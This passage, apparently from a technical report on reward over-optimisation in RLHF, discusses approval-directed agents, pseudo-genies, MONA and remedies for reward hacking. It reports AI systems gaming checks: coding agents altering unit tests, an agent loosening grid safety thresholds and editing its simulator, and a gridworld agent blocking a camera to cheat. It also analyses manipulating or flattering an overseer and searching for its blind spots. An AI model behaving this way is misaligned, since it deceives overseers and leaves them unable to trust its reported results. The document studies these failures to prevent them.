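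A test on random pairs cannot distinguish these two reward models. The first selects an answer with an invented source about 10% of the time under best-of-10 sampling and 99% of the time under best-of-500. The second still selects answers close to the best available.

A test that uses ordinary answers can miss extremal Goodhart. If invented sources occurred in one answer in a million, a test with 10,000 comparisons would have a 98% chance of containing none, and the first reward model would probably appear perfect. Reinforcement learning could still make such answers common, since a policy that gave only such answers would have a KL divergence of just 13.8 nats.

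Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and finds that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results in RLHF.

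A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it picks the best of several answers better than it predicts how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions on mathematics, programming and other subjects. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. They also trained policies against 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, provided they suited the policy. If the reward model and the policy came from different language models, or had been trained on different kinds of prompt, the results were much worse, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that labelling training data with a reward model instead of the project's own AI judge produced significantly worse models,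 even though the reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2.

One reason is that a benchmark's answers may differ from those the policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of answers from a public dataset and answers written by the policy. They used ArmoRM in place of human judges. The table shows three of these reward models and a fourth, which they made by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

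| Reward model | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance of scores on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on both, half the prompts each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM with scores squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

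A developer relying on the dataset would choose the third reward model over the first, although the third is less accurate on the answers it will have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the third were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Even the third column covers only the answers the policy gives before training.

The last column shows a different problem. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, however well the reward model ranks them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. If the spread of the scores shrinks to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth and the lower bound increases by a factor of 4.6.

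In the experiment, the policy improved more slowly with the squeezed version of ArmoRM than with reward models that made many mistakes. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of reward models, since the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate one that improved the policy slowly. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

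A reward model that improves the policy slowly makes training longer but does not lower quality. Accuracy matters more as training continues. In the first few passes, some imperfect reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM's scores did, but their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. More accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. In best-of-n, which depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

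## Using a predicted judgement as an instruction or as a target

An AI can use a prediction of someone's judgement as an order to carry out or as a score to maximise. The two uses can lead to very different behaviour, even when the predictions are equally accurate.

### One full server, four systems

Suppose an AI has to deal with an office file server that is nearly full. Deleting a large folder labelled "duplicates" would free more space than any other option, and an administrator who saw it on a list of proposals would probably like it. But the folder holds the only copies of some old contracts.

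An AI that obeys stated instructions deletes temporary files older than 90 days only after the administrator tells it to. A pseudo-genie predicts that the administrator would give this instruction and deletes the files without asking. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly the administrator would rate each available action on reflection, then takes the one with the highest estimate. A policy trained with RLHF may respond to a full server without comparing actions, but earlier training has made it more likely to give the kinds of response that a reward model scored highly.

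| System | What it searches over | What it selects for |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys a stated instruction | Ways to carry out the order | Completing the order |
| Pseudo-genie | Instructions the person might give, then ways to carry one out | How likely the person is to give the instruction, then completing it |
| Approval-directed agent | Actions available now | The highest predicted rating |
| RLHF-trained policy | Responses it samples during training | The highest reward-model score, minus the KL penalty |

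*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of the failure in the last row. It splits the reward into a true part, which measures how acceptable a response is, and a spurious part, which measures something that labellers happen to reward, such as neatness. Under the e^(r/β) rule, each part multiplies a response's probability by its own factor.

Suppose acceptability and neatness have equal weight. Deleting temporary files scores 0.9 for acceptability and 0.2 for neatness, an average of 0.55. Deleting "duplicates" scores 0.2 and 1, an average of 0.6. If the reference policy proposes both plans equally often, the trained policy proposes the second, harmful plan 1.6 times as often as the first at β = 0.1 and 148 times as often at β = 0.01.

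### What search does with a rare mistake

Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is harmful but rated above all the others, like the "duplicates" plan. The administrator would order such a plan only once in 10,000 decisions, because people mostly order what they have thought of themselves. The table compares four ways to use a perfect prediction of this administrator.

| Method | Chance of the harmful plan per decision | Expected number in 10,000 decisions |
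|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Draw an instruction according to its probability | 0.01% | 1 |
| Take the top-rated of 100 random plans | 1% | 100 |
| Take the top-rated of 10,000 random plans | 63% | 6,300 |

The administrator makes the same mistake in every row, and the AI predicts it correctly. A system that samples predicted instructions repeats the mistake as often as the administrator would make it, while one that searches for high ratings repeats it far more often.

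The pseudo-genie's advantage disappears if people often give the harmful order. If administrators would order it to delete "duplicates" 5% of the time, a pseudo-genie that samples from the predicted instructions will delete the folder 5% of the time. If most administrators would give that order, a pseudo-genie that follows the likeliest instruction will delete the folder every time. Predicting instructions therefore does not narrow the judgement gap on ordinary orders.

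Using probabilities instead of ratings also limits the damage from some prediction errors, because the probabilities of all possible instructions must add up to 1. If the predictor gives the order about temporary files a 90% chance, all other orders together get 10%. A bizarre order can be chosen only if the predictor shifts much of that 90% away from the ordinary one. Ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a thousand plans can each score 9 out of 10, and an overrated plan needs only 9.1 to be chosen over all of them.

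This restraint is a drawback if the rare plan is brilliant instead of harmful. A pseudo-genie will almost never try it, while taking the top-rated of 10,000 plans will find it 63% of the time.

### How search can return after the order

A pseudo-genie is safer when the orders it predicts are specific, because an order that leaves the method open makes the AI search for one. "Delete temporary files older than 90 days" leaves little to decide, but with "Free as much space as you can", the AI could consider deleting the "duplicates" folder again.

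Software agents already find unwanted ways to complete orders. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites evidence that coding agents exploit or modify unit tests, the small programs that check their work, when this earns reward. Wang and colleagues describe agents that call a search tool, as their instructions require, and then guess the answer without using the results. A pseudo-genie could perfectly predict the order "make the tests pass" and still alter the tests to carry it out. An AI obeying a spoken order could do the same, so replacing the person with a prediction neither creates this fault nor removes it.

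A pseudo-genie can also end up searching for approval, by rewording a question until it predicts a yes. Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's weak claim on the condition, among others, that the conversion to a pseudo-genie introduced no new cases of the system optimising what it presents to its user. A real administrator would notice if a genie proposed the same deletion in 5,000 different wordings. Predicting the administrator's answer takes very little compute, and the prediction need not take earlier attempts into account, so one of the wordings may well get a mistaken yes.

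Christiano's classifier for objectionable instructions has the same weakness. He conceded that "something may go wrong" if plans were optimised to get past it, but thought this should never happen.

He also acknowledged that people search when they choose their own instructions, since they look for the best order they can think of that won't kill anyone. He argued that this puts little extra burden on the predictor, because an administrator who weighs five options is unlikely to come across the one plan in 10,000 that would fool people.

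### Approval-directed agents and their ceiling

Christiano described the approval-directed agent in December 2014, a year before the debate about pseudo-genies. In his example, an AI called Arthur chooses its actions by predicting how a person called Hugh would rate them.

Hugh has to judge actions, which is easier than judging the whole future that an AI might bring about. Christiano suggested starting with a simple agent and a human overseer, then improving both together. He also expected mistakes to do less damage than they would in an AI with a fixed goal. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave half-heartedly, but would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values.

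Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of the two, Arthur or Hugh, is less able. In chess, Arthur might see a winning sacrifice but will not play it if Hugh would still think it a blunder after long study. Arthur also cannot play a move that Hugh would admire if Arthur cannot recognise it as good. Christiano thinks that if Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected, the extra intelligence is wasted.

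Christiano noted that if Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, Arthur would just be doing what Hugh instructs. Ratings become more useful than instructions when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge.

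Hugh can prevent this by giving ratings that reflect the stakes. Suppose he rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is lower than the detour's, so Arthur takes the detour. Hugh has no equivalent way to prevent the mistake in a pseudo-genie that follows the most likely instruction, because there is a 99% chance that he would say "drive across". To choose the detour, the pseudo-genie would have to predict what Hugh would say if he knew only what the AI knows.

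### Plans a person would approve by mistake

Yudkowsky objected that approval-directed agents might find a plan that the user would approve but that would kill the user. Other parts of the system could push towards extreme proposals until they reached one that the user would approve by mistake. He expected Christiano to add a new safeguard whenever someone pointed out such a case, and thought the two of them might never agree on whether the finished design was safe.

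This failure involves no prediction error, so a better predictor would not prevent it. It could even make things worse, because an inaccurate predictor might by luck underrate the fatal plan that the person would rate highly.

The mistakes can be ordinary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that a tired overseer may approve plans quickly and accept any rationale that reads fluently. Optimising an AI for such approvals can reinforce the conditions that weakened the overseer's judgement. An agent that can predict what an overseer will fail to inspect could also choose when to present a plan. Christiano's design avoids some of this by predicting a considered rating instead of a hasty one. But if nobody has opened the "duplicates" folder, longer thought won't reveal that it holds original contracts.

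Christiano foresaw part of the problem in 2014, when he wrote that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he did not understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. He proposed making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Before trying thousands of descriptions of the same deletion, the agent would predict whether Hugh would approve. Hugh would presumably object to a search for his blind spots, so the agent would not start one. He would rather it checked whether the files had copies elsewhere.

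A program cannot choose every step by predicting Hugh's approval, because the prediction itself takes computation. Christiano accepted that at some level a program moves data simply because that is its next instruction. His largest concern was whether approval-directed steps at a low level would produce approval-directed behaviour overall. He thought this might be more fragile than building goal-directed behaviour from goal-directed parts.

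Modern training adds another difficulty because it adjusts a neural network according to its outputs, so developers do not choose each internal step. Christiano first thought this kind of search probably could not produce an approval-directed agent. He later changed his mind, but made it his main priority to handle this case or identify the exact obstacle. Internal approval would answer Yudkowsky's objection if developers could build it, but the proposal doesn't explain how to do so with a trained network.

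### Present approval and future approval

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) explains a distinction that Abram Demski drew in 2018 between an agent that maximises the approval it will receive and one that judges plans by its overseer's present approval. The first has a reason to deceive or manipulate its overseer, because changing the overseer can earn approval. The second does not have this reason, because the overseer does not currently approve of being manipulated.

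In Christiano's numerical example of the difference, flattering Hugh raises all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates honesty 0.1 above flattery. He would rate flattery 0.5 and honesty 0.6 if he had not been flattered, and 0.7 and 0.8 if he had. An agent that maximises the rating it receives will flatter Hugh, since flattery gets 0.7 and honesty gets 0.6. An approval-directed agent compares ratings that Hugh gives in the same state of mind, so it chooses honesty either way. To learn that Hugh rates honesty higher, it needs him to rate some actions that it did not take.

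The protection is weaker if manipulation reverses Hugh's preferences. Suppose Hugh now rates waiting at 0.8 and manipulating him at 0, but would rate them at 0 and 1 after the manipulation. An agent that maximises the rating it receives will manipulate him. If an approval-directed agent thinks there is a probability p that it will do so, its expected ratings are

waiting: 0.8 × (1 − p)

manipulating: p.

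Manipulating Hugh is the agent's better option if p is above 0.44. The agent could therefore manipulate Hugh because it already expected to. Christiano's main protections against this were to keep the set of available actions small and to ask how Hugh would rate an action if the agent did not take it.

Byrnes argues that human pride already works somewhat like present approval. Suppose Alex has come to take pride in being honest because Hugh, whom Alex admires, values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by pretending to be honest. But Alex imagines how Hugh would react to that plan and finds the plan appalling. Other motives might still outweigh this reaction, but Byrnes takes the example as evidence that an intelligent agent can work this way.

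Demski raised two problems that Byrnes does not claim to solve. An AI might need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer, which might diverge from the real one. The substitute also could not judge a plan that relies on concepts the overseer does not understand. A commenter on the post added that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts from what is good. Consulting the overseer at random, as in the counterfactual loop, could reveal when imagined approval had drifted from the overseer's real approval.

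Judging plans by present approval does not solve Yudkowsky's problem either. The administrator already approves of deleting the "duplicates" folder because its label is misleading, so the plan would pass without changing anyone's mind.

The AI-safety researcher Alex Turner more broadly criticises agents that try to get high marks from a grader, meaning any part of the system that evaluates plans. He argues that an agent that values diamonds will tend to come up with plans involving diamonds, while one that values high marks from a diamond grader may come up with plans such as studying how the grader works. Turner counts approval-directed agents among those that seek high marks, with an idealised form of human approval as the grader.

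If Turner is right, assuming that plans are drawn at random understates the danger, because training could teach the agent to generate the kinds of plan that its grader overrates. If such plans made up one in 100 candidates instead of one in 10,000, picking the top-rated of 100 candidates would select such a plan 63% of the time instead of 1%.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that an agent that values diamonds also has to choose plans using some model of their consequences, and a plan can fool that model too. He asked how training would instil the right values. According to Turner's summary, both thought getting good results from an agent that optimises a grader would be at least very hard.

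Turner's criticism applies less directly to a pseudo-genie. If developers train the predictor only to be accurate, training doesn't reward the AI for making any particular instruction seem more likely. The criticism would apply if another part of the system searched for proposals that the predicted person would accept.

### Judging outcomes instead of actions

All four systems in the server example could instead receive a goal and a score for the result. This is attractive because a developer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective of this kind will tend to cause a catastrophe.

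One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes, which creates the risk of a serious blackout. Creating that risk takes competence, because an agent that did nothing would leave the grid as it was, and one that made random changes would struggle to get any of them accepted.

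Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information needed ≥ D / a.

Here *a* is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* is a KL divergence between the performance level that counts as safe and a benchmark slightly above the average result of optimising a goal unrelated to what people want. If the safe level is 0.5 and the benchmark is 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the objective must contain at least 2.3 billion bits of information about people's preferences.

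One comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 could supply at most about 1% of this total. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. A single outcome of the coding agent's work is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe.

The bound depends heavily on how finely one divides the outcomes. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that grouping helps little if the outcomes in a group are all attainable in the same environments. But suppose one group contains every future in which the grid runs normally and nobody tampers with its safeguards. A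 capable agent could nearly always achieve one of those futures, so *a* would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to a few bits. Language models also learn a great deal about human preferences from ordinary text, before they are trained on any comparisons. The theorem gives a reason to distrust detailed outcome-based objectives, but it does not show that every realistic one needs an impossible amount of information.

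Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that assess actions directly, such as imitating what people do. A pseudo-genie's choice of instruction is closer to the second kind. But if the predicted instruction is "reduce outages", carrying it out can bring back all the problems of objectives that score outcomes.

### MONA: training on one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method that resembles an approval-directed agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later in the task. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step that makes later rewards easier to collect dishonestly. The researchers call this multi-step reward hacking if it needs at least two steps that would not earn the reward on their own.

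MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to maximise

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the present action will be for the rest of the task. The agent gets no credit for later rewards. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*, a blog post with the same short title as the paper, explain that the agent's foresight now comes from the overseer's judgement instead of from optimisation over many steps. They cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as the source of the idea.

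In one experiment, a language model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A second language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem properly. The program's reward depended on the share of these tests it passed, with a penalty of 0.002 per character of code. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and repeated the experiment ten times with each method. They told the first model to behave like a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

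After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. The program returned its input unchanged, which took eight fewer characters than sorting the list and so reduced the penalty by 0.016. The model trained with MONA sorted the list.

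Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that MONA gave the first step no credit for success in the second, so the model gained nothing by making its tests easier. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The overseer did not need to recognise that easy tests were a form of cheating.

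The second experiment used a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box earned as many points as the agent would lose in 100 steps, so cheating always earned more if the agent had time.

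Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the original team's released data.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The original team also started one agent with a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA stopped the cheating. In another version of the experiment, the agent cheated more often as they increased the number of steps it optimised over.

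A MONA agent can do better than one that copies its overseer. Suppose the overseer's usual action leads to a result worth 5, but a different first action would lead to a result worth 7 if the overseer then took over. An agent that imitates the overseer gets 5, while a MONA agent takes the better action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately measures what the overseer could achieve from each point, MONA does at least as well as perfect imitation. It will still miss actions whose value the overseer cannot foresee, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first.

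MONA also does not prevent cheating in a single step. A chatbot can flatter its user in one reply, so sycophancy remains possible. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs, rather than MONA itself, removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such failures are easier to detect, and advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

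A commenter on the blog post asked whether the agent would learn to impress its judges without doing useful work. Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu link, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. The agent would waste some time but still be useful. This is reassuring when the overseer can see and reverse a mistake, but less so when the first mistake is approving an action that deletes the only copy of a contract.

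The source of the approval also matters. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safest end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real result and rewards that, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the result. The agent learned to exploit how the copy made decisions, and multi-step reward hacking returned.

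The near-perfect result on the grid depended on an ideal overseer. The researchers had calculated the value of every move from a policy that did the task as intended. Heath replaced this overseer with a learned one, which predicted whether each action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. In the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this result does not show whether MONA would stay safe with predicted approval and longer training.

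## Ways to limit over-optimisation

MONA changes which rewards an action gets credit for. Most other remedies keep ordinary RLHF or best-of-n and try to get more improvement from an imperfect reward model before quality falls. Nearly all of them address the prediction gap but not the judgement gap.

### Early stopping and the KL penalty

The simplest remedy is to stop training while gold reward is near its peak. A KL penalty might do better, because it penalises every departure from the reference policy and so could favour those that raise reward enough to outweigh the penalty. Gao and colleagues tested penalties of several sizes, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the penalty acted like early stopping. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence from the reference policy, where its gold reward was about the same as that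 of an unpenalised policy at the same divergence.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, an explicit penalty on divergence from the initial policy raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but produced no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. One plausible reason is that the penalty discourages changes to the policy that don't raise the proxy reward, which leaves more of the permitted divergence for changes that the reward model scores too highly. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. They also found that PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and could not explain why.

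Later results are consistent with this but do not settle it. All the runs in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* included a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001), yet after one round of training the gold reward still collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a KL-penalised policy can fall short of the best achievable guarantee whatever the value of β. Neither paper includes an experiment like the one from 2022, which varied only the penalty.

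Early stopping also requires a way to choose the stopping point. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a tighter limit leaves information unused and a looser one risks over-optimisation. But their formula is hard to use as a stopping rule for reinforcement learning. It allows at most 7.6 nats of useful divergence for 1,000 comparisons, whereas in the iterated experiments, which collected preferences on 1,000 instructions per round, the collapse came at around 200 nats. Since much of the divergence in reinforcement learning is unrelated to quality, developers still need some independent measure of quality to find where it peaks.

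Stopping early limits the damage from both the labellers' mistakes and the reward model's, but it corrects neither. In the earlier sycophancy example, answers that agreed with the user became much more common within a fraction of a nat.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to trust a high score less when it may be wrong. Researchers first tried this with ensembles, training several reward models and combining their scores. They can use the average or the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. If one model overrates an answer, the others may not. But if all of them have learned from similar comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all overrate a 2,000-word answer, and their similar scores will make the rating seem reliable.

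Ensembles have had mixed results. In a 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, policies trained on an average score, or on a score with a penalty for disagreement, reached a peak gold reward about a fifth to a quarter lower than a policy trained without such protection. In the iterated experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using only the latest one. Taking the lowest score worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million, and by the fourth round it came close to the best method in the study. Both sizes are small, so the trend may not continue in larger models.

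### Pessimistic best-of-n

Huang and colleagues asked how well best-of-n can do with an imperfect reward model. Let ε be the typical size of the reward model's error on the reference policy's answers, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Let C measure how much more probable a good policy makes its answers than the reference policy does. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of that good policy is

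shortfall ≤ C/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain an excellent answer, and the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. If C is 16 and ε is 0.01, the bound is lowest when n is around 217, where it allows a shortfall of around 0.22. No method can guarantee a shortfall below √C × ε, which is 0.04 in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot always reach that limit, even with the ideal n.

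Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy makes a rare answer common. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by

(r − λ)/β, or by 0 if r is below λ,

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

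Suppose nearly every answer scores 0.5, but one in a million scores 1 because of an error. With β = 0.01, the KL-penalised policy gives the overrated answer practically every time. The chi-squared policy raises that answer's probability 51-fold, to about one in 20,000. The two penalties use β on different scales, so the same value does not make them equally strong, but the example shows how differently they treat an outlier. If the one-in-a-million answer were in fact excellent, the chi-squared policy would still rarely give it.

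To apply the rule without further training, the developer draws n answers to estimate λ. The algorithm then goes through a fresh batch, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. Drawing more answers approximates the same cautious policy more closely, instead of selecting more extreme scores. For any fixed β, increasing n therefore cannot push quality below a certain level. On school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy under the pessimistic rule rose and did not fall afterwards.

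Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, partly retract the criticism of best-of-n made in the earlier paper, which Block also worked on. They note that in the earlier experiments a well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the pessimistic rule, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. They also argue that average reward is a doubtful measure when people only supply comparisons. They prefer the win rate, which is how often an answer is truly better than a random one from the reference policy. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

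Too large an n still does harm. A simpler proposed fix is to draw many answers and choose at random from the top-scoring fraction. Choosing from the top fifth makes any given answer at most five times as probable as before. If the reward model misjudges 2% of random pairs, its predicted win rate against a random answer can then be wrong by at most 5 × 2 = 10 percentage points. The predicted win rate for the top fifth is 90%, so the true rate is at least 80%. For the top twentieth, the prediction rises to 97.5%, but the possible error rises to 40 points, so the guaranteed win rate falls to 57.5%. For a fixed fraction, drawing more answers does not weaken the guarantee.

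A win rate ignores how bad the losing answers are. A dangerous medical recommendation and a slightly clumsy sentence each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that having few misjudged pairs does not guarantee a high average reward. The measure that Huang and colleagues used is more relevant for tasks where a rare answer could do great harm.

### Training to limit regret

Training can be too pessimistic about errors in the reward model. In a standard form of robust training, developers assume that the model's scores may be off by a certain amount and choose the policy whose worst possible reward is highest. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should instead limit regret, which is the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned under the same true rewards.

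Suppose a reward model scores three possible answers to a prompt 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in these scores could total as much as 2. The standard method gives the first two answers half the time each, even though the first has a higher score. Minimising the worst regret gives the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. If the second answer is really worth 4, this policy averages 3.25, so its regret is 0.75. If the first is really worth 5, the policy averages 4.25 and has the same regret. Always giving the first answer could lead to a regret of 1, and the even split could lead to a regret of 1.5.

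A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to solve this exactly, so Wang and colleagues approximate the solution. They add a bonus to the reward for high-scoring answers that the policy seldom gives, which makes the policy less likely to settle on a single answer. The assumed error grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The rest of the method follows GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

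The method was tested on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy agreed with a separate, larger gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, measured as the improvement over the starting policy and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Divergence at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-limiting training | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
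| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 33 |
| Standard robust training | 0.79 | 33 |

The new method peaked 13% higher than GRPO and needs very little extra computing. A cruder version, which gave the whole bonus to a single answer in each group, peaked at only 1.17. The researchers also used the gold model to estimate the proxy's initial error and to tune other settings, so a developer would need a better judge than the proxy to repeat their procedure. The method raises the peak but does not prevent a later decline, and the researchers observe that every method they compared can get worse if the policy moves too far.

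### Fresh labels

When a reward model is fitted to the starting policy's answers, its training data contain little evidence about the answers that training later produces. In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, refit the reward model and train again. Gao and colleagues predicted how much this would help using their reinforcement learning formula, in which a policy at distance d gains d(a − b·ln d).

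Suppose training covers the same total distance in k rounds, each of length d/k. If every new reward model is as good as the first, each round gains (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

total gain = d(a − b·ln d) + b·d·ln k.

The first part is the gain from a single round, so fresh labels add b·d·ln k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, as in the earlier example, one round gains 1.36. A second round adds 0.94, a third 0.55 and a fourth 0.39. Relabelling helps only by restarting the part of the curve that *b* governs, where the policy produces answers outside the reward model's training data. It does not reduce the ordinary noise that lowers *a*.

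The derivation assumes that *a* and *b* are the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they point out that it must fail at some point because ln k has no upper limit.

The 2025 study of iterated RLHF ran four rounds with simulated labels and a policy of 410 million parameters. Gold reward improved in successive rounds, but for most methods the gains became small after the third. The formula also predicts shrinking gains, but it describes a policy that continues from where the last round left it. In the experiment, a policy trained this way over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them. The best results came from returning to the original policy each round and training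 it against a reward model fitted to all the comparisons so far.

Some of that improvement came from having four times as much data. But reward models fitted only to the latest round's comparisons, with no more data than the first round, also did much better than a single round and avoided the collapse at high divergence, so labels on current answers help even without extra data. The researchers also compared the spread of proxy scores with the spread of gold scores during training. The two spreads became more alike as the policy approached the kind of answer in the latest comparisons, and less alike once it had gone past that kind of answer.

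Like each new round of labels, the random consultations in Christiano's counterfactual loop collect human judgements on the cases that the system now produces. The two methods differ in how quickly they reveal a rare fault. A round of 1,000 comparisons covers 2,000 answers, so a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing. If the reward model overrates that fault and training raises its frequency to one in ten, the next round will contain about 200 examples for labellers to find. A pseudo-genie that doesn't search for high scores leaves the fault at one in 10,000. Random consultations may then take a long time to reveal the fault, but it also does far less damage.

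New labels cannot correct a mistake that labellers keep making. In the contract example, they would still choose the smooth summary that omits the penalty clause, and each refitted reward model would learn that choice again. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other and end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Relabelling is also expensive and slow, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes, because people have to judge a new set of answers before each round of training.

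### A penalty for a known bias

If developers know what labellers wrongly reward, they can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues work out how much to subtract for sycophancy. On prompts where the user states or implies a false belief, they replace the reward r with

r − λ·A,

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. With s as the tilt strength, the right penalty is

λ = (1/s) · ln(m₁/m₀),

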